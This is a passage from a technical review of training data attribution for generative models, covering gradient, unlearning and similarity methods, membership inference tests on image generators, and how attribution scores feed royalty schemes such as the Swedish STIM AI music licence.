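These results conflict with those of Chang and colleagues, whose gradient method, TrackStar, easily beat BM25 on a similar test but did no better than chance on Wikipedia here. Berdoz and colleagues left out TrackStar's task-specific curvature correction, but it had beaten BM25 without that correction too. The difference may come from the size of the model or the choice of query, since Chang and colleagues traced short answers to fixed questions and Berdoz and colleagues traced whole generated passages. The test used here also counts finding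 a passage that makes the text less likely as a success, which favors a method that ranks by absolute change.

Berdoz and colleagues also tested attribution by retraining, using four texts generated by the Gutenberg model. For each text, they removed the 20, 50 or 100 passages that each method ranked highest and trained the model again from scratch. The loss on the text rose most when they removed the passages DABGO had chosen. This is the right kind of evidence, but four texts are too few to establish how large DABGO's advantage is.

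*Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) uses per-example gradients but avoids computing them twice. Training already calculates the parts of each example's gradient and then discards them. Traceprop compresses and stores them during training, together with the K-FAC curvature matrices. When fine-tuning a model with 1 billion parameters, this added 2.6% to the training time, compared with 10.7% for the best single-pass version of LogIX, an existing tool. With 6.9 billion parameters, the figures were 11.3% and 27.0%. Developers have to turn on the recording before training starts, so Traceprop can't be used on models that have already been trained.

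Retraining was the check on accuracy only for a very small transformer, where Traceprop's LDS was 0.641 and LogIX's was 0.639. Nautival also tried fine-tuning a pretrained model with 160 million parameters. No method scored above 0.07, and the retrained models varied too much to separate the methods. He suggests that such a model relies mostly on its pretraining, so no single fine-tuning example matters much. If he is right, poor LDS results for fine-tuned models may partly reflect how little influence individual examples have.

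### What do gradient rankings respond to?

A high gradient score may reflect the form of an answer more than its subject. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote five sets of questions in seven answer formats, including true or false, multiple choice and structured data, and compared gradients between the 35 datasets. After a correction for noise, the cosine similarity was near 0.4 for different tasks with the same kind of answer, and near 0 for the same task with different kinds of answer. This pattern held across eight models and throughout training.

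The same pattern appeared in training data that LESS, a gradient-based selection method, had chosen for three benchmarks. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the share of examples with single-letter answers was 3.7 times as high in the data LESS chose as in the available data.

Kim and colleagues' results undermine the inference that a highly ranked example taught the model the subject matter. They don't show that gradient methods misjudge influence, because Kim and colleagues did no retraining. Answering with a letter is part of what a model has to learn, and examples with letter answers may really teach it. Kim and colleagues concede that training on examples in the right format often improves benchmark scores. A suitable correction may also reduce the effect of format on the rankings. TrackStar gives less weight to the parts of the gradient that all queries in a task share, such as those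 that come from the wording of the question template, and this raised its MRR on the Wikipedia sentences from 0.295 to 0.365.

Word overlap has a similar weakness. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models and found that BM25, which scores word overlap, often matched texts because they shared a prompt template. It also found almost no correlation between the rankings from gradients and those from text embeddings.

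Shortlisting similar photographs to save time worked well on MSCOCO, but with text, a shortlist based on embeddings could easily leave out the examples that a gradient method would rank highest. Schoenegger and Roth advise against using one kind of method as a filter for another. Their study involved no retraining, so it shows that the methods disagree but not which is right.

### Tracing generated music

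Text-to-music generators are often diffusion models, so the methods for images carry over more directly. In *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, Choi, Koo and colleagues at Sony trained one on a private collection of 115,000 tracks, or about 4,356 hours of music in many styles. The model generates up to two minutes of stereo sound from a text prompt. Earlier work they cite applied influence functions to a model trained on only about 200 hours of piano performances.

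They used the version of mirrored unlearning that Wang and colleagues developed for images in 2024, taking a single step to forget each generated track. To choose the settings, they made the model forget 40 of its own training tracks and checked whether each one came first in its own ranking.

The model pads short tracks with silence to reach two minutes, so forgetting a short track mostly meant forgetting silence, and the forgotten track ranked only about 6,600th on average. When Choi and colleagues ignored the padding during unlearning, the forgotten track always ranked first. They also got better results by updating all the transformer layers, whereas Wang and colleagues had done best with only the layers that process captions.

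Each query takes about 40 processor-hours. Forgetting one track takes 20 minutes on an H100, and measuring the loss on every training track takes about 5 hours on eight H100s. MUCS needs less than one processor-hour for MSCOCO, which has slightly more items, though they are thumbnail images.

For 16 generated tracks, Choi and colleagues compared the unlearning scores with those of four other methods.

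| Method | What it uses | Correlation with unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | The generator's activations | 0.56 |
| CLAP | Embeddings from a separate audio and text model | 0.46 |
| CLEWS | Embeddings that recognise versions of the same piece | 0.32 |
| RPS | The generator's last layer, with gradient information | 0.11 |

Unlearning concentrated its scores on a few tracks, while the similarity methods spread them more widely. The moderate correlation with CLAP does not independently support either method, because Choi and colleagues had used CLAP similarity to help choose the unlearning settings. The test with forgotten training tracks is also easy to pass, because any similarity method would rank an exact copy first without measuring influence.

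None of these comparisons involved retraining, so they show how the methods differ but not which is most accurate. There is some reason to doubt unlearning in particular, because the same form of it did barely better than chance in removal tests on images by Serrà and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the music study. It may work better on music, and Choi and colleagues tuned it carefully for their model. Researchers could test this on a music generator small enough to retrain, before anyone uses such scores to divide royalties.

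## Can attribution without the model support claims of copying or payment?

An illustrator who thinks an image generator has copied her work can rarely inspect the model. Zhao and colleagues proposed NDA, their patch-based method, partly because people seeking copyright protection against proprietary models have no access to gradients. They also argue that people can often tell which pictures probably inspired another without knowing how it was made, and on this view NDA makes that ordinary judgement precise. Zhao and colleagues say such judgements rest on "perceived similarity" rather than "parametric causality", and apply equally to the work of a neural network, a painter or a natural process.

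This is a reasonable defence of using NDA to look for possible sources, but it also shows why the scores are weak support for an accusation. If a score applies equally to a painter who never saw the training images, it can't show that a generator used them. NDA gives the same scores for every model, including one trained on completely different data. In the experiment by Kadkhodaie and colleagues, two models trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces generated nearly identical faces. Given one of the first model's faces and the second model's training set, NDA would divide all the credit among photographs the first model wasn't trained on.

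*Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) explains that an infringement claim in the United States traditionally must show both access and similarity. For AI, the paper takes access to mean that a specific training example directly influenced the output. A resemblance score is relevant only to similarity.

Zhao and colleagues do not regard NDA's scores as proof that a model used the data. Liu and colleagues, whose TID and TIDE methods do use the model, warn that attribution scores alone do not establish copying or a right to compensation. They want people to consider the scores alongside independent evidence.

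### Testing whether a model trained on a work

Membership inference can supply some of that evidence, because it asks whether a particular model trained on a particular item. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, developed a test that requires only sending prompts to a generator and looking at the results:

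1. Take the suspect image and its caption, or have another network write a caption.
2. Have a language model rewrite the caption many times, changing its wording, style or content.
3. Generate ten pictures from each version.
4. Measure how well the pictures match the suspect image, and average the best matches.
5. Compare this average with the result for the original caption.

The test assumes that a model fits its training images so closely that slightly different captions produce much the same picture. Rewording the caption of an image the model never saw should change the output more.

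On four versions of Stable Diffusion, the test's AUC for telling used images from unused ones was 0.66 or 0.67, where guessing would give 0.5. With the threshold set to wrongly flag at most 5% of unused images, the test identified only 14% to 18% of the used ones. Seven earlier tests scored no higher than 0.61 in the same comparison, although some used the model's internal calculations.

Suppose a generator was trained on 100 of a photographer's 1,000 pictures. If the test flags 15% of these and 5% of the rest, it flags 15 used pictures and 45 unused ones. Three out of four flagged pictures would be false alarms, so a positive result for a single picture is weak evidence that it was used.

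Testing many pictures together works much better because the weak signals add up. Qi and colleagues reached an AUC above 0.95 with sets of 30 images. An artist whose whole portfolio was on a scraped website therefore has a much better chance than someone with one picture. She would still need similar pictures that the model can't have seen, such as unpublished work, for comparison. The signal would also be weaker if the developer had used only a few of her pictures.

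Qi and colleagues also tried their test on three closed systems, DALL·E 3, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, where it did better than an earlier method. Outsiders don't know what those systems trained on, so they counted images from LAION-2B, a public collection, as used in training and Flickr images released after January 1, 2025 as unused. They filtered the two groups until a classifier could barely tell them apart, which makes it less likely that the test merely detected the age or source of the images. But it is still an assumption that the systems trained on the LAION-2B images. All three systems date from 2025 or earlier, so it is unclear how well the test works on newer ones.

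Even knowing for certain that a work was in the training set would not show that it influenced a particular picture, since most training images have little effect on most outputs. Strong evidence of membership, together with a close visual match, might help a claim of copying, but it would not show how much the work contributed to the picture.

### The missing training set

NDA doesn't need the model, but it does need the training set, and a claimant usually has only her own works. NDA divides all the credit among whatever images the user supplies, so if an illustrator supplies 200 of her own drawings, they will share all the credit even if the generator trained on none of them. The ranking could still help her find which of her drawings is closest to the generated image. CLIP similarity doesn't divide up credit, but she would need other people's drawings for comparison to know whether a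 similarity of, say, 0.8 is unusual.

If the developer trained on a public collection, a claimant can search it. Otherwise, the claimant depends on what the developer discloses. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Under the European Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used and the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

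The template does not require a list of individual works, and developers can describe much of their private data in general terms. The illustrator might therefore learn that a developer had scraped the site that hosts her portfolio, but not whether the developer had kept any particular drawing. Knowing about the scraping would still give her a good reason to run a membership test on the whole portfolio.

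### What happens when scores determine payment?

Some attribution errors are acceptable when calculating payments but not when accusing someone of copying. *Attribution, Compensation, and Economics* (2026), an article from the US law firm Venable, argues that attribution need only be fit for purpose, because music royalties already rely on samples, proxies and negotiated rules. This argument is good when errors are random, since they tend to average out over thousands of outputs, but less convincing when they consistently favour certain works or when owners can produce them deliberately.

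Similarity measures appear to make consistent errors. Deng and colleagues trained one model on 5,000 extracts from piano performances and fine-tuned another on 28,000 pieces from transcribed pop songs, then compared measures of musical similarity with gradient-based estimates of influence. The measures and estimates agreed on the most influential pieces but matched poorly overall. Similarity may therefore be adequate for spotting near-copies, but it does badly on the many smaller contributions that a royalty pool also has to pay for.

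Payments also depend on the rule that converts scores into money. If payment were proportional to the scores, FrED's tenth power would turn a 60–40 split between two paintings into 98–2. In economic simulations by Deng and colleagues, the payment rule strongly affected income inequality among creators.

Duplicates are a more immediate problem, as they were for GMValuator. The earlier example of NDA's calculation had three training patches with weights of 0.58, 0.35 and 0.06. Suppose that each belongs to a different owner and that the weights determine payment. If the first owner uploads a second copy, its exponential enters the sum twice, and her share becomes

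$$\frac{2 \times 0.779}{2 \times 0.779 + 0.472 + 0.082} \approx 0.74$$

Ten copies would raise the owner's share to 0.93. A stranger who uploaded one copy under his own name would receive a share of 0.37 and reduce the real owner's share from 0.58 to 0.37.

Leave-one-out and Shapley payments require a value for the whole collection. This example uses the exponential of the closest match, which is 0.779. Without the first patch, the value falls to 0.472, so leave-one-out pays that patch's owner the difference, 0.307, or 39% of the total. Shapley payment averages the difference each patch makes over every order in which the patches can be added. The table shows the three owners' shares of the total.

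| Payment rule | Before copying | After the first owner adds a copy |
|---|---|---|
| NDA weights | 0.58, 0.35, 0.06 | 0.74, 0.22, 0.04 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.39, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Shapley | 0.68, 0.29, 0.04 | 0.78, 0.19, 0.03 |

Leave-one-out payment removes the incentive for owners to copy their own work, but it lets a rival eliminate an owner's income by uploading a copy of her work. Shapley payment avoids this problem. It still rewards copying, but less than NDA's weights do in this example.

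That reward is a general feature of Shapley payments. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that, when data has diminishing returns and copies add no value, an owner who splits copies between two identities never loses and can gain. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) shows the effect with two parties who pool handwritten digits to train a classifier. As one party added copies of its data under new names, its total payment rose and the honest party's fell. The paper also proposes another way to value the data, which removed the gain in that experiment.

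A simpler remedy is to calculate leave-one-out or Shapley payments by owner instead of by file. In the example, the first owner's share would stay at 0.39 or 0.68 after a second copy was added. This works only if owners can't register under several names. Grouping by owner doesn't help with NDA's weights, because an owner's total still rises with each copy. The payer would have to remove duplicates first, and small edits could hide copies from a search for exact matches.

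Treating a few large companies as the owners would make false identities easier to police and Shapley values easier to calculate. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) considers data-based Shapley payments practical only for sharing revenue among a few major providers, partly because they often require retraining on several subsets. Retraining a small model on all 32 combinations of five record labels is feasible, but 100,000 songwriters have far too many combinations. Using a similarity score instead of retraining would take less computation, and *AME* (2026) does use CLIP similarity as the value that its Shapley calculation divides. However, CLIP's mistakes about which works mattered then lead to errors in the payments.

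Methods that use the model can be manipulated too. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024) presents an attack that needs only the target model's predictions and exploits the fact that many attribution methods tend to give unusual examples high scores. By altering their data, attackers raised their payments by 185% to 643% in tests on image classification and text generation.

If attribution scores are this unreliable, a fixed fee may work better than royalties. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026), an economic analysis of generated music, concludes that royalties suit creators whose influence a platform can measure precisely and that fixed fees suit the rest. Creators with highly recognisable styles would in principle gain from royalties, but the paper finds current audio attribution too noisy to track their contributions.

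### The Swedish licence and other schemes

Attribution is already part of at least one collective licence. In September 2025, STIM, a Swedish society that collects royalties for more than 100,000 songwriters, composers and publishers, licensed music to the AI company Songfox. *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*, an announcement from CISAC, the international confederation of such societies, describes a trial with two start-ups and a deliberately limited repertoire. STIM's *License for AI services* requires licensees to use an approved attribution provider to determine which recordings and works influenced the generated music, and how much. Licensees need a new licence to train a new version of the model.

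STIM plans to use attribution to divide only part of the money. It divides the payment for training equally among all the licensed works. It plans to divide the payment for generated music by influence where attribution gives a reliable basis, and otherwise by how the service used the works in its training data. Licensees initially submit monthly analyses so that STIM can evaluate the technology, which it calls "relatively new and untested". The launch announcement is much less cautious and presents every output as traceable to the works behind it.

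The preferred provider is Sureel, whose method is proprietary. *Generating Music, Paying Musicians*, a newsletter article on the licence, reports that developers have to build Sureel's technology into training, where it learns "static attribution vectors" that help estimate each work's percentage of influence. Sureel's patent, *Model-based attribution for content generated by an artificial intelligence (AI)* (Aykut and Kuhn, 2024), also describes a procedure that starts during training. The STIM licence is therefore not an example of attribution without the model. It depends on the developer's cooperation and, according to the newsletter article, can't help artists collect from Suno or Udio, which trained their music generators without Sureel. STIM's published terms don't mention any test against retrained models, so outsiders can't judge how accurate the percentages are.

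The provider may also not be independent. The launch announcement stresses that attribution must come from a neutral third party, but according to Music In Africa's *Warner Music Group agrees to acquire AI attribution firm Sureel*, Warner agreed to buy Sureel in June 2026. A provider owned by a major record company has a financial interest in the scores when that company's catalogue is in the training data. STIM can approve other providers, and independent tests of their methods would help it choose.

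Creators could be paid on resemblance alone without the developer's help, if someone could supply the training music. *Output-based attribution for content, including musical content, generated by an artificial intelligence*, another patent, describes a system that cuts a generated track into segments, measures the distance between their embeddings and those of training segments, and pays the creators according to those distances. Adobe researchers built a similar system for images, EKILA, in 2023. According to Adobe Research's *TokenTrace at CVPR 2026*, EKILA matched generated pictures to training images by visual similarity and used the matches to pay creators. Both approaches would face the same objections as NDA.

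Not all commercial schemes claim to measure influence. Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* lists Musical AI, Sureel and Soundverse as start-ups that promise to track influence at the level of the model. LANDR, SourceAudio and Lemonaide instead divide money by how much each owner contributed to the dataset, which requires no attribution. Musical AI reports the influence of individual songs as percentages, according to SOCAN Magazine. SoundBreak AI trains on music licensed through its partners, according to The AI Musicpreneur, a trade blog. For images, Bria's *Advancing equitable AI development* promises data owners continuing payments based on attribution, though this is the company's own description.

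Attribution is easier for AI search engines, because they retrieve documents for each answer and can record which ones they used. *Compensation Design* (2026) describes Index, a scheme by the start-up Parallel that pays publishers according to estimated Shapley values when AI agents use their work. Calculating those values requires testing the answer with different sets of documents, but no retraining. But *MaxShapley* (2025) finds that the payment rules of search engines that promise compensation remain opaque, with no clear evidence that these search engines pay sources according to their relevance to the answer.
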